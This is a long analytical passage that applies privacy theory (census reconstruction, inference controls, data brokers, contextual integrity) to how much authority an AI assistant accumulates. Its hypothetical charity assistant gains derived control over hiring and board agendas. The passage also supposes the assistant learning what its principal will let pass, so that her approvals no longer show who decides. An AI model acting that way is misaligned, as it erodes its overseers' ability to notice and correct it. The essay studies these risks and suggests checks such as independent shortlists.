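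Muralidhar (2022) objects in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that many different sets of records fit the same tables and each assigns different identities, so matching names to one of them proves little. The current version of the study mostly answers this objection. Many solutions exist for the country as a whole, but every one has the right sex and age group for each record, and at most 20% of records can be wrong about race or ethnicity. However, these results apply to the file after swapping, so a record may not match what the person wrote on the form.

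Ruggles and Van Riper objected that guessing works as well as the attack, and for the population as a whole they are right. Assuming that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 46% of the commercial matches, a higher share than the attack gets right. Such a guess also reveals nothing that a person told the census, since it would work equally well if she had never answered.

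Abowd and colleagues reply that the people at risk are those who differ from their neighbours. They looked at 3.4 million people in the uniquely solved blocks who differed from the local majority and were the only person of their sex and age group there. With accurate outside data, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was correct for about 95% of those matches. Guessing the majority race was correct about 2.5% of the time, but that comparison is unfair because the group consists of people for whom that guess tends to fail. A fairer baseline is to guess each race as often as it occurs in the block, which was correct about 20% of the time. The gap between 20% and 95% is good evidence that the tables leaked individual answers.

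It is less clear whether anyone would bother to exploit the leak. Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, read 230 newspaper articles on worries about census privacy and found only five that mentioned disclosure to people outside the government. Most of the rest were about prying by the government itself. According to the review *Anonymization*, the census is also the only known case in which records were successfully rebuilt this way from real statistics chosen in advance.

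For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 data through the new system, the attack was right about only 22% of the same vulnerable group, about as accurate as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households instead still left the attack right about more than 75% of the group. But the new system also put deliberate error into every population statistic for places smaller than a state, as Ruggles (2024) complains in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*.

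That policy ended on June 4, 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all new Census Bureau statistics. The Bureau must now publish in less detail or, as a last resort, withhold figures. The ban also covers swapping, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the 2030 census can't use the method from 2010 or the one from 2020. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), written for people who use public data, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both, as does the privacy researcher Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. APDU also reports that even critics of the 2020 method are worried.

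Dinur and Nissim's result implies that publishing fewer and coarser figures can defend against reconstruction. But rounding without randomness has no finite ε, so the Bureau can no longer add up the privacy loss of new releases in this way.

### A model of authority: blocs of votes

Authority has no equivalent of ε, but political scientists have for decades measured one kind of control, the power of a vote. Their models fit decisions made by many people, some of whom rely on the same AI model.

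Suppose a professional association decides by simple majority, and a share w of its members ask the same AI model how to vote and follow its advice. These members vote as a bloc even though they haven't conspired. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of such a bloc's power in 1954. In their method, members join the Yes side one at a time, in random order. The member who gives Yes a majority is pivotal, and a member's power is the proportion of all orders in which that member is pivotal.

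For the bloc, this is easy to calculate if the other members are so numerous that we can treat them as a continuous mass of size 1 − w. The bloc is equally likely to arrive at any moment while that mass builds up from 0 to 1 − w. It is pivotal if Yes has less than half the votes before it arrives and at least half afterwards, which means that the votes already there lie between ½ − w and ½. That interval has length w, so the bloc's power is

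w / (1 − w), for w up to ½.

A bloc with 20% of the votes has a power of 0.25, one with 40% has 0.67, and one with 50% has 1. Doubling the bloc from 20% to 40% multiplies its power by 2.7.

A stricter comparison keeps the number of followers the same. If two different models each have 20% of the members and advise them independently, the same reasoning gives each model a power of 0.22, or 0.44 together. If all those members used one model, its power would be 0.67, about 50% more, even though no member had handed over anything more. This superadditive effect would occur if two competing assistants switched to the same underlying model.

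The formula assumes that every order of joining is equally likely, that the bloc never splits, and that no other blocs exist. Another large bloc on the opposite side would change the result.

### Two hundred votes among ten thousand

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, had approached voting power differently, by assuming that the other voters choose at random. Suppose 10,000 members vote Yes or No at random, and 200 others all follow the same AI model. The difference between the random voters' Yes and No votes averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100, so the bloc's 200 votes equal two standard deviations. The bloc loses only if the random voters oppose it by more than 200 votes, which happens about 2.3% of the time. It therefore wins about 97.7% of the time with under 2% of the votes.

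A single member among 10,000 coin-flippers is on the winning side about 50.4% of the time. Each of the 200 would have odds very close to that if they also flipped coins, so their advantage comes from voting together. The share of votes needed for that advantage shrinks as the electorate grows, because chance differences between the two sides grow only with the square root of the number of voters. Among a million coin-flippers, 2,000 votes cast together, or 0.2%, would do as well as the 200.

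Unlike coin tosses, real votes are correlated, because voters read the same news and belong to the same parties. Margins are therefore much larger than chance would produce, and a small correlation among the other voters removes most of the bloc's advantage. Suppose the chance of a Yes vote is the same for all 10,000 members but varies from one ballot to the next, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around one half. The standard deviation of the difference between Yes and No votes then rises from 100 to about 1,000, and the bloc of 200 wins only about 58% of the time.

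At current usage levels, an AI product's calculated voting power depends heavily on these assumptions. The 10 million people who had Muse accounts in October are about 2.6% of the population of the US and Canada. In a referendum where everyone there voted and all 10 million followed Muse's advice, the Shapley–Shubik formula would give the bloc a power of 0.027, which is negligible. Yet the bloc would be practically certain to win if everybody else flipped coins, and would win about 60% of the time if everybody else swung together as in the last example.

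None of these is a forecast. People can have an account without taking political advice from the model, and an agent that votes as each user would have voted creates no bloc. The relevant share, w, is the share of deciders who would all change their decision if the model's advice changed. If a model had 40% of the market and half its users followed it in this way, w would be 20% and its power 0.25 rather than 0.67. Market share can also understate w, since products with different names may run on the same model.

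### Why a simple budget for authority could fail

Privacy losses can be added up because they are all measured in the same unit, ε. If one table about income and another about illness are published, the total loss is at most the sum of the two. Control has no agreed unit. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much writing on the loss of control to AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that it depends on whose control is in question and at what level. For example, a charity's director can lose control of the mail but still control the charity. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't yield a number that could be added up.

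Even for votes, which can be counted, different measures give different results for how control grows with a bloc's size. On the Shapley–Shubik measure, a bloc that grows from 20% to 40% of the votes more than doubles its power. In Penrose's model, where the other voters choose at random, a bloc of 100 wins 84% of the time and a bloc of 200 wins 98%, so the second hundred votes add less than the first.

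The charity assistant's grants combine because one feeds another. Like most grants, they are not votes in a majority decision, and adding up their separate scores misses how they interact. In the case of the duplicate bills, sorting the mail would have cost nothing by itself, and approving invoices by itself would have cost perhaps $360 before the director noticed. The total in a budget would be $360, but together the two grants cost $2,160.

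Privacy loss doesn't have this problem, even though facts about a person also reveal more in combination, because differential privacy allows for the worst combination from the start. Each release has to be safe to within ε even against a reader who knows everything else, and adding noise makes that possible. An exact count published without noise has no finite ε, so no privacy budget could include it.

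A budget for authority would need grants with the same property, so that the harm each could do was limited no matter what else the assistant controlled. This is possible for money. The charity's limit of $200 per invoice restricts the size of each payment but not the number of payments, much like answering unlimited questions at a small ε each. If the bank instead capped the assistant's total payments at $500 a month, the charity could not lose more than that each month through those payments, even if the assistant also ran the mail and the bookkeeping. A bank can't set such a limit on shortlisting applicants or drafting the board's agenda. The director could count applicants or agenda items, but one omitted item may matter more than all the others.

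## Inference: facts never disclosed and decisions never handed over

A budget can cover only the decisions that somebody has handed over. The charity's director never let the assistant choose staff, so hiring is not on the list of grants. Yet the assistant's other tasks may already largely determine who gets a job. Computer scientists met a similar problem with facts in the 1970s and 1980s, when they found that database users could work out the contents of hidden records.

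### Facts that nobody looked up

The US military wanted databases that people with different security clearances could share. In such a database, every item has a level, such as unclassified or secret, and the software shows users nothing above their own level. *NCSC Technical Report*, a National Computer Security Center guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, describes two ways this can fail. In the inference problem, users deduce a secret from items they have permission to see. In the aggregation problem, a collection is secret although no single item in it is. The usual example is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is secret. In both cases, users can learn secrets from the meaning of data they are allowed to see, without breaking into the system.

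Aggregation and inference overlap. Sushil Jajodia, in a workshop paper that Burns (1993) published in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, counts aggregation as one form of inference. Ashby and colleagues suggest that the phone book rule could protect the size of the agency or the identity of special employees. If it protects the size, the danger is one particular inference, and keeping the whole book secret is a rough way to block it. Likewise, someone who feels that eight grants of authority are too many ought to be able to say which further decision those grants settle.

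Many inferences only narrow down the possibilities. In one of Jajodia's examples, a plane's destination is secret, but the ground crew has to know how much fuel to load, which is a clue to the destination. Jajodia would still tell the crew if so many destinations need the same amount of fuel that knowing it reveals little.

Also, no one can know exactly what a user already knows. Researchers often simplify the problem by considering only inferences from data inside the database, which they call the closed-world assumption. But real users also have common sense, knowledge of their trade and other people's files.

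### Two totals and one salary

In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer gave the example of an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. The database hides individual salaries but provides totals, so a user asks for the total salary of all the professors and then the total for the men. The difference is the woman's salary, just as the difference between the firm's May and June totals was the pay of the employee who left.

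Blocking any total that covers too few people, say fewer than five, may not protect the salary. If the department has 12 professors, the totals cover 12 people and 11 people, so both pass. Checking each query by itself fails because neither total reveals the salary without the other.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, had already explained why ordinary computer security misses this. An operating system checks independently whether a user may make each request to read or change a file, and it keeps no history of what the user has already received. A secure database needs that history, because whether an answer is safe depends on the earlier answers.

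Their own example has nine political donors and 12 published totals. Each total covers three donors who share a trait, such as an industry or a region. The totals are enough to calculate every donor's exact contribution, and outside knowledge makes this easier. The sugar donors and the northeastern donors have two people in common, and the sugar total is $30,000 higher, so anyone who knows that the third northeastern donor gave $60,000 can tell that the third sugar donor gave $90,000.

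Dobkin and colleagues also proved how much protection a history can provide. Suppose that every query asks for the total of k people, that no two queries have more than r people in common, and that the user knows l of the values in advance. To learn a new value, the user needs at least

1 + (k − l − 1)/r

queries. With groups of 10, an overlap of at most one person and no prior knowledge, that is 10 queries. If the database has at least 91 people, 19 queries are always enough. A database that stopped after nine would be safe from this attack, but the software has to remember every earlier query to enforce either the overlap rule or the limit of nine.

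Denning and Schlorer call a check audit-based if it uses such a history and memoryless if it doesn't. Jajodia warns that an audit may be too cumbersome in practice. An audit also fails if two users each ask half of the questions and compare their answers.

### How data brokers make profiles

Data brokers sell inferences about consumers. The best official description of the business is still the Federal Trade Commission's *Data Brokers* (2014), for which the agency ordered nine companies to explain how they worked. One of them had 3,000 data segments, or categories, for nearly every U.S. consumer.

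The brokers begin with what the Commission calls actual data, such as a person's address, age and purchases. They get it from government records, websites and shops, but mostly from other brokers. Seven of the nine traded data with each other, so to find the source of a fact, a consumer might have to trace it through a series of companies she had never heard of.

Data brokers then derive further data. A boating licence suggests an interest in boating, and two Ford cars suggest loyalty to Ford. Finally, they sort people into segments using a rule or a statistical model. A segment called "Soccer Moms" might contain all women aged 21 to 45 who have children and have bought sporting goods in the last two years. To build a model, a broker takes people who bought camping gear last year, finds what else they have in common, and searches its files for others like them. It can then sell a list of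 people interested in camping gear, some of whom have never bought any or told anyone they were interested.

Brokers also invent the segments' names. "Rural Everlasting" consists of single people over 66 with little education and low net worth. "Urban Scramble" has a high concentration of Latinos and African Americans with low incomes. Other segments include "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest". Nobody ever disclosed being "Rural Everlasting", because a broker made up that category.

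A broker doesn't need to keep a profile, and two of the nine stored long lists of events instead. In the Commission's example, one entry records that Jane Doe opened a bank account and gave her address as 123 Main Street. Another connects that address to a fraudulent transaction, and others show that a man opened a phone account from there ten days after someone reported him dead. A search for Jane Doe brings these entries together and links her to an address with a suspicious history, though she may have had nothing to do with it.

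Companies use these products to choose whom to advertise to, check customers' identities, detect fraud and look people up. The Commission accepted that some of this benefits consumers, especially fraud prevention. But people had few ways to correct mistakes. Of the four brokers that sold identity and fraud checks, two let people see some of their data, and only one let them correct it.

### How often the profiles are right

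Brokers' inferences about web users are often poor. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested 19 brokers that label people by their browsing. It compared the labels with what survey panel members had said about themselves.

| Label | People with the label who fit it | People in general who fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
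| Man | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

An advertiser looking for men aged 25 to 54 would have done slightly better by picking web users at random. The accuracy of the interest labels is less impressive than it looks because many people like sport anyway. The figures in the table are averages, and the brokers differed widely. For men aged 25 to 54, the best was right 42.4% of the time and the worst 12.3%. Shared computers explain some of the errors, since the labels for men were right 51.4% of the time in households without children but only 37.2% in households with them. The right-hand column describes the wider population, not the survey panel, so small differences between the columns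 mean little.

Neumann told The Record that profiles sold in 2024 were no better than those of eight years earlier. But all these tests concern advertising profiles, many of them based on browsing, so they provide little evidence about the files that brokers build from names, addresses and court records.

The errors are also uneven. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, tested 15 brokers and found that they are more likely to profile better-off people, and to profile them accurately. Brokers therefore tend to be wrong about the sort of people they label Rural Everlasting. A wrong guess costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent, but if a lender or an employer relied on it, the person it described would be harmed, as the Maryland teacher was when her arrest record was wrong.

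### Broker regulation in 2026

American federal law treats brokers differently depending on how their customers use the data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over data that companies supply for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and housing, but it generally does not cover data supplied for marketing. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal that would have brought many more brokers under the Act.

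California goes further with DROP, a website opened on January 1, 2026, where a resident can send one deletion request to every broker registered in the state. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), more than 600 brokers receive these requests. Each request takes effect again every 45 days, which matters because brokers keep buying new data. Before DROP, people had to find each broker's own form, and reporters found that 35 brokers had used code to hide their deletion pages from Google's search results.

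The first enforcement deadline was August 1. By mid-July more than 300,000 people had asked for deletion, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). They made up less than 1% of the state's population. The state's privacy agency also fines brokers that fail to register on time. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that one Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400, but a fine of that size would not worry a large firm.

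Another law, which the governor signed on September 27, covers ordinary businesses, which could previously refuse to delete customer data that they had obtained from somebody else. From January 1, 2027, they must delete it wherever they got it, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), and they may keep a list of people whose data should stay deleted when new data arrives.

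These laws remove much of the data used to draw inferences about a person who requests deletion. They do less about what a broker has learned from everybody else. A model of who buys camping gear still works after one camper has her file deleted, and it needs only a few facts about her to classify her again.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

A broker's model usually predicts one thing from one kind of data. Language models can draw conclusions from almost any text, and they pick up small cues about traits such as age and gender, as Tech Policy Press points out.

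In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer traits such as location, age, occupation and income. The model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne, and the model names the city.

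The correct answers in this test came from people who had read the comments and judged the traits themselves. The 85% is therefore the rate at which the model agreed with careful human readers on traits those readers could work out. It doesn't mean that a model can discover 85% of what there is to know about a stranger. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors are probably better at this. The human readers also needed much more time than the model, and the time required used to protect most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

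### Does an inference violate privacy?

Suppose a shop works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. She told nobody, and the shop looked only at its own receipts. Lawyers disagree about whether the shop has affected her privacy.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from it, although the conclusions often matter more. They proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

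The European Court of Justice has moved unevenly towards protecting inferences. In 2014 it ruled that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, even though the facts in it were. In 2017 it ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data, because they were about him and could affect him. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that made officials publish their partners' names, which can reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The Court held that the strict rules for sensitive data apply even to information that reveals such facts indirectly.

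California's privacy statute counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can therefore ask to see the inferences a business has made about them, even those drawn from public records. The attorney general's official opinion does not bind the courts.

These decisions mostly establish that people have rights over an inference once it exists. Whether drawing the inference was wrong is a separate question, and the legal scholar Jeffrey Skopek thinks it usually isn't wrong, at least on privacy grounds. His *Untangling Privacy* distinguishes a loss of privacy from a violation of it. A person loses privacy when somebody comes to know something about her. Whether her privacy was also violated depends on how they came to know it, for example by opening her letters.

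In *Privacy in Numbers*, Skopek (2016) applies this to predictions about health. Skopek argues that a prediction often causes no loss of privacy, because knowledge requires a justified true belief and predictions often fall short of that. Skopek also argues that even when a prediction does amount to knowledge, gaining that knowledge by inference cannot violate privacy norms.

The argument about knowledge works well against the brokers in the table. A company that labels someone a man aged 25 to 54, and is right a quarter of the time, has not learned anything about that person. But the argument depends on inferences being inaccurate, so it weakens as models improve.

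The argument about paths is the more important of the two because it does not depend on accuracy, but the professor's salary is a hard case for it. The user who subtracted one total from the other did only arithmetic, yet most people would say the professor had lost her privacy and somebody was to blame. A defender of Skopek could blame the university, because publishing both totals in effect published her salary. That answer is reasonable when one institution released everything, but it is less helpful when 20 companies each released one harmless fact and a broker combined them, since none of the 20 disclosed the result. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) asks of such cases whether the norms for the original data are enough for what people infer from it.

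Skopek thinks some uses of inferences are harmful, such as when an employer rejects an applicant because of a health trait inferred from other information in the application. He thinks such cases are often misdiagnosed as privacy violations, which leaves room to object to them as unfair or discriminatory. Wachter and Mittelstadt could accept this criticism and keep almost all of their proposal, because a duty to show that an inference is relevant and reliable makes sense for any important decision, whether or not the inference violates anyone's privacy.

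### Derived control

None of these writers was discussing authority, but the inference problem has a close counterpart there. Derived control is control over a decision that was never handed over but is settled by decisions that were. Suppose the outcome of a decision D depends only on smaller decisions d₁ to dₖ:

D = f(d₁, d₂, …, dₖ).

If a set of smaller decisions determines a larger decision D, whoever makes all the smaller ones also determines D, no matter who signs the final document. Database designers call this kind of relationship a functional dependency. This is why hiding a field doesn't keep its value secret if the visible fields determine it.

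In practice, D usually also depends on the principal's own choice, p. The system's derived control is complete if no choice she would realistically make could change the outcome, and partial if she can still choose among the outcomes that remain.

Suppose the charity advertises a job and 60 people apply. While sorting the mail, the assistant files six oddly formatted applications as routine mail. It shortlists four of the remaining 54 and books their interviews, but one candidate withdraws because every available time clashes with her current job. The director interviews the other three and, after careful thought, appoints one. The assistant had already eliminated 57 of the 60 applicants, even though the director never handed over the decision about whom to hire.

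We can measure this roughly by counting the halvings needed to reduce the field to one person. Going from 60 to one takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 halvings. The assistant's cut from 60 to three accounts for 4.3 of them and the director's choice for 1.6, so the assistant did about 73% of the narrowing. That figure is too high if many applicants were hopeless. If any sensible reader would have rejected 50 of them, the real choice was among 10 people, and the assistant did about 52% of the narrowing. As with Jajodia's fuel, the important thing is how many possibilities remain open, so a shortlist of 20 would have left the director much more of the decision.

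Anyone who delegates shortlisting can fairly be expected to know that it affects hiring. But she delegated the mail and the meetings many months earlier, when no job was vacant, and neither grant mentions staff. If she considers only whether the assistant is good at shortlisting, she is using a memoryless check. To see the full effect on hiring, she would have to ask what the assistant already does with applications before and after shortlisting.

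### Deciding a vote by choosing its order

Derived control can also be complete without removing a single option. Suppose three trustees must choose between renovating the office, hiring a fundraiser and saving the money. They rank the options like this:

- Trustee 1 prefers the office, then the fundraiser, then saving.
- Trustee 2 prefers the fundraiser, then saving, then the office.
- Trustee 3 prefers saving, then the office, then the fundraiser.

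One majority prefers the office to the fundraiser, another prefers the fundraiser to saving, and another prefers saving to the office. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. For example, if the board first votes between the fundraiser and saving, the fundraiser wins and then loses to the office.

The assistant determines the result by drafting the agenda, even though every trustee votes freely and none has handed over a vote. It need not favor any option, since listing them alphabetically would also determine the result. Political scientists have long studied this as agenda control. Agenda control requires majority preferences that form a cycle, which may be uncommon on a small board, and trustees who vote for what they prefer at each stage. It also stops working as soon as somebody notices and asks for a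 different procedure.

### A score that is already a decision

European judges have considered a case of derived control. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. European law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

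In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap. Only the agency could explain the score, but it would not have owed the woman an explanation because the bank made the decision.

The court considered how much the final decision depends on the earlier step, regardless of how the work is formally divided. We should ask the same about the charity's shortlist. But the case concerns one score that strongly influences one decision. It doesn't establish how courts should treat a dozen minor steps when the final decision doesn't depend strongly on any one of them.

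### Predicting what the principal will accept

An AI system can also gain derived control by predicting its principal. After 18 months of reading the director's mail and drafting her replies, the assistant has far more evidence than a few Reddit comments would provide, and it can make a good guess at what she will approve.

This may be harmless if the assistant proposes exactly what the director would have chosen. She still has control in an important sense, because different preferences would have led to a different proposal. But most decisions have several acceptable answers. For example, she might approve any of five venues for the annual meeting. If the assistant proposes one of them and she agrees, her preferences have ruled out the bad venues, but the assistant has chosen among the good ones.

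People tend to keep an option someone has already selected for them. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. The question was hypothetical, and the director knows more about her charity than most people know about organ donation, so the effect on her may be smaller. Still, someone who approves 30 proposals in a morning is unlikely to think of alternatives to each.

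Better prediction makes this kind of control harder to notice. A system that can predict the director's limits can always stay within them, so she never has a reason to object. A year without corrections may mean that the assistant serves her perfectly, or that it has learned what she will let pass. A developer who trains a system on users' approval rewards both, and the record of approvals looks the same in either case.

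### When the principal looks

Derived control is easier to undo than an inference. A broker can infer from data alone that someone is pregnant, and she can't make the broker forget it afterwards. The assistant controls hiring only as long as the director accepts its work, and she can take the decision back by spending an afternoon reading all 60 applications.

The comparison also fails over accuracy. On Skopek's account, a false inference is no loss of privacy because nobody has learned anything. But an assistant's control over a decision doesn't depend on its accuracy. An assistant that shortlists the wrong people for a job settles who gets it just as much as one that shortlists the right people.

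So two charities with identical lists of grants can differ greatly in how much derived control their assistants have, depending on how often somebody checks the assistants' decisions. Even a little checking helps, but it catches some errors much more reliably than others. Suppose the director reads 10 of the 50 applications that the assistant considered and rejected. If it wrongly rejected one good candidate, she has a 20% chance of finding that person. If it rejected eight good candidates for the same bad reason, such as a gap in their employment, she has an 86% chance of finding at least one of them. Spot checks can therefore reveal a consistent bias but do little to protect any particular applicant. They also can't reveal the six applications that the assistant filed as routine, because those were not among the 50.

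The applicants themselves cannot override anything, so the director's power to intervene helps them only if she uses it.

The number of times the director overrules the assistant is a poor measure of who is in control, because a low number has two opposite explanations. A better test would be for her to make her own shortlist from the original mail once or twice a year, before seeing the assistant's. If the two lists largely agree, the assistant's part in hiring has probably changed little. If they differ, she can see which decisions she has been approving without making.

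## Contextual integrity: whether a flow fits the setting it came from

The charity's director can make her own shortlist to find out how much of the hiring her assistant has been doing. To judge whether that is too much, she also needs a view of what an assistant should be allowed to decide. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, developed such a standard for personal information, which she called contextual integrity. Under her theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the legitimate norms of its social setting.

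Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, set out to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. Street cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards mostly record things that anyone nearby could have seen, so people who equate privacy with secrecy have trouble saying what the violation is. She answers that every part of life, including life in public, has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains the two kinds of norm in Nissenbaum's article. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may ask or reveal. A patient tells a doctor about her symptoms but not her investments, and does the reverse with a financial adviser. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. For example, a friend may hear about someone's love life but not be entitled to repeat it.

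### Four theses and five parameters

In 2019 Nissenbaum restated the theory as four theses. Each builds on the one before, so a reader can accept the early ones without accepting the later ones.

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its setting, or at least doesn't break them.
3. A complete norm specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes.
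4. People should judge the norms themselves by the interests at stake, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting.

Under the first thesis, sharing information does not in itself reduce privacy. Tenants who show a landlord their finances and lawyers who tell clients where they studied give up no privacy, because those flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the common view that people trade privacy for convenience or security.

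The settings in the second thesis are areas of social life such as health care, education and politics. Each has its own roles, activities and purposes, and Nissenbaum regards the purposes as the essence of a setting.

The transmission principle, the condition under which information passes, is the least familiar of the five parameters. Consent is one example, but information can also pass in confidence, for money, or because a judge has issued a warrant. A street camera changes the principle by removing reciprocity. A shopper can see the passers-by who see her, but she can't see who is watching the screen.

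These details help answer an argument that frustrated privacy scholars for years, that a customer can't complain if a data broker gathers information about what is in her cart, because fellow shoppers can see it too. Nissenbaum replies that ten people who each see the cart on a different occasion are not equivalent to one party that records and stores it all. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is different, and one might add that the other shoppers soon forget what they saw.

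Solove objects to a combined file because it reveals new facts and gives its holder power. Nissenbaum can object before anyone has shown either effect, because a new recipient is enough to call the flow into question. Two large surveys she ran with the business ethicist Kirsten Martin offer some evidence that ordinary people think this way. The surveys varied the details of short descriptions of data use, and all five parameters affected people's judgments. When a description left one out, people could interpret it in different ways.

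### Judging a new practice

To assess a new practice, Nissenbaum first describes it using the five parameters and compares it with the established norms. If a priest repeats a confession to a third party, the information reaches the wrong recipient and the condition of secrecy is broken, so the practice violates contextual integrity on its face. She treats this judgment as provisional, because rejecting every departure from custom would also rule out many improvements.

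Next she asks who gains and who loses, and how the practice affects values such as fairness and political freedom. Many privacy debates stop there, weighing, say, a patient's interest in secrecy against an employer's interest in healthy staff. Nissenbaum also considers the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that an employer will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

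Until this comparison is complete, she presumes in favour of the established norm because she sees it as a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since some norms became established because they suited powerful people. She hopes the evaluation will expose such norms.

### The data food chain

Inference makes this procedure harder, because the harmful information may never have flowed from anyone. Nissenbaum describes a data food chain, in which people derive higher-order data from lower-order data. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Later a man greets the priest and mentions that his was the first confession the priest heard. A guest who heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer, though neither man told her so.

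Companies routinely infer new facts from the data they hold, and Nissenbaum thinks they conveniently assume that the rules for the data also cover the inferences. Suppose a medical insurer buys a fitness-tracking company's records and uses step counts, weight and diet to predict which customers have heart disease. Customers shared their step counts under loose rules, and the insurer assumes that those rules cover its prediction too, although a doctor who diagnosed the same disease would have to keep it confidential.

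If a shop can infer a pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and toiletries, most people would sooner extend the strict norms about pregnancy to the purchase data than treat the pregnancy as loosely as the purchases. Nissenbaum argues that norms don't carry over automatically in either direction, because being able to make an inference doesn't determine whether making it is acceptable. One has to evaluate the flow of the inferred fact separately, and this may justify tighter rules on the raw data.

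She compares this to making fertiliser bombs. The Oklahoma City bombing took about as much fertiliser as a 12.5-acre cornfield needs, so the purchase would not have looked suspicious. Nobody would defend making a bomb by pointing out that each ingredient is harmless and legal to buy. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register. The danger of the bomb led to a proposed rule about an ingredient, but farmers could still buy it. Americans likewise came to accept limits on the use of Social Security numbers after seeing how thieves used them.

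Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for the data at the bottom of the chain, such as mouse clicks, satellite coordinates and readings from motion sensors. Readings of temperature, light and movement can reveal where people are in a building, though a manufacturer of heating and lighting controls insisted that its product raised no privacy issue because it recorded nothing else. No social norm covers a sensor reading, so Nissenbaum concedes that her theory can't be used to judge one until somebody works out what it means. She once believed that judging flows case by case would protect privacy well enough, but now thinks there are far too many flows for that. She would put the burden of proof on the companies that process the data.

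### Walzer's spheres

Nissenbaum's article builds on a theory about power from *Spheres of Justice* (1983), in which the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a society distributes many different goods and that each has its own proper criterion. *Michael Walzer’s Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) gives Walzer's main examples: medical care should go to those who need it, public honour to those who deserve it, and offices to those qualified for them. Walzer accepts large inequalities within one sphere. A politician may have far more political power than her neighbour, as long as it doesn't get her better medical care or a better school for her children.

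He objects to dominance, his term for when holding one good lets people command many others. Money is the usual dominant good in modern societies. His general rule is that nobody should receive a good merely because she has another, without regard to what the good she receives is for. He calls it tyranny when officials use political power to get goods from other spheres. One of his cases is George Pullman, the maker of railway carriages, who built a town around his factory and tried to run his workers' lives as he ran his machines. Pullman's success in business entitled him to profits, but not to govern a town.

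Nissenbaum extended this idea from goods to information, and her article's abstract calls public surveillance "injustice and even tyranny". Applying contextual integrity to AI authority therefore returns it to its original subject. Walzer considered political power the most dangerous good in human history.

His rule fits the charity fairly well. When the director delegated the board's agenda to the assistant, it was already handling the mail, the meetings and the news. It seemed the natural choice, probably because nobody else had such a complete view of what had come up. Control of the mail had led to control of the agenda, much as money leads to influence.

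The director can fairly say that she didn't choose the assistant merely because it had the mail, since having read everything qualifies it to list what the board might discuss. But this defence doesn't extend to deciding what the trustees will not hear about. They meet partly to supervise the director, and knowing the mail doesn't qualify anyone to decide how closely they do it.

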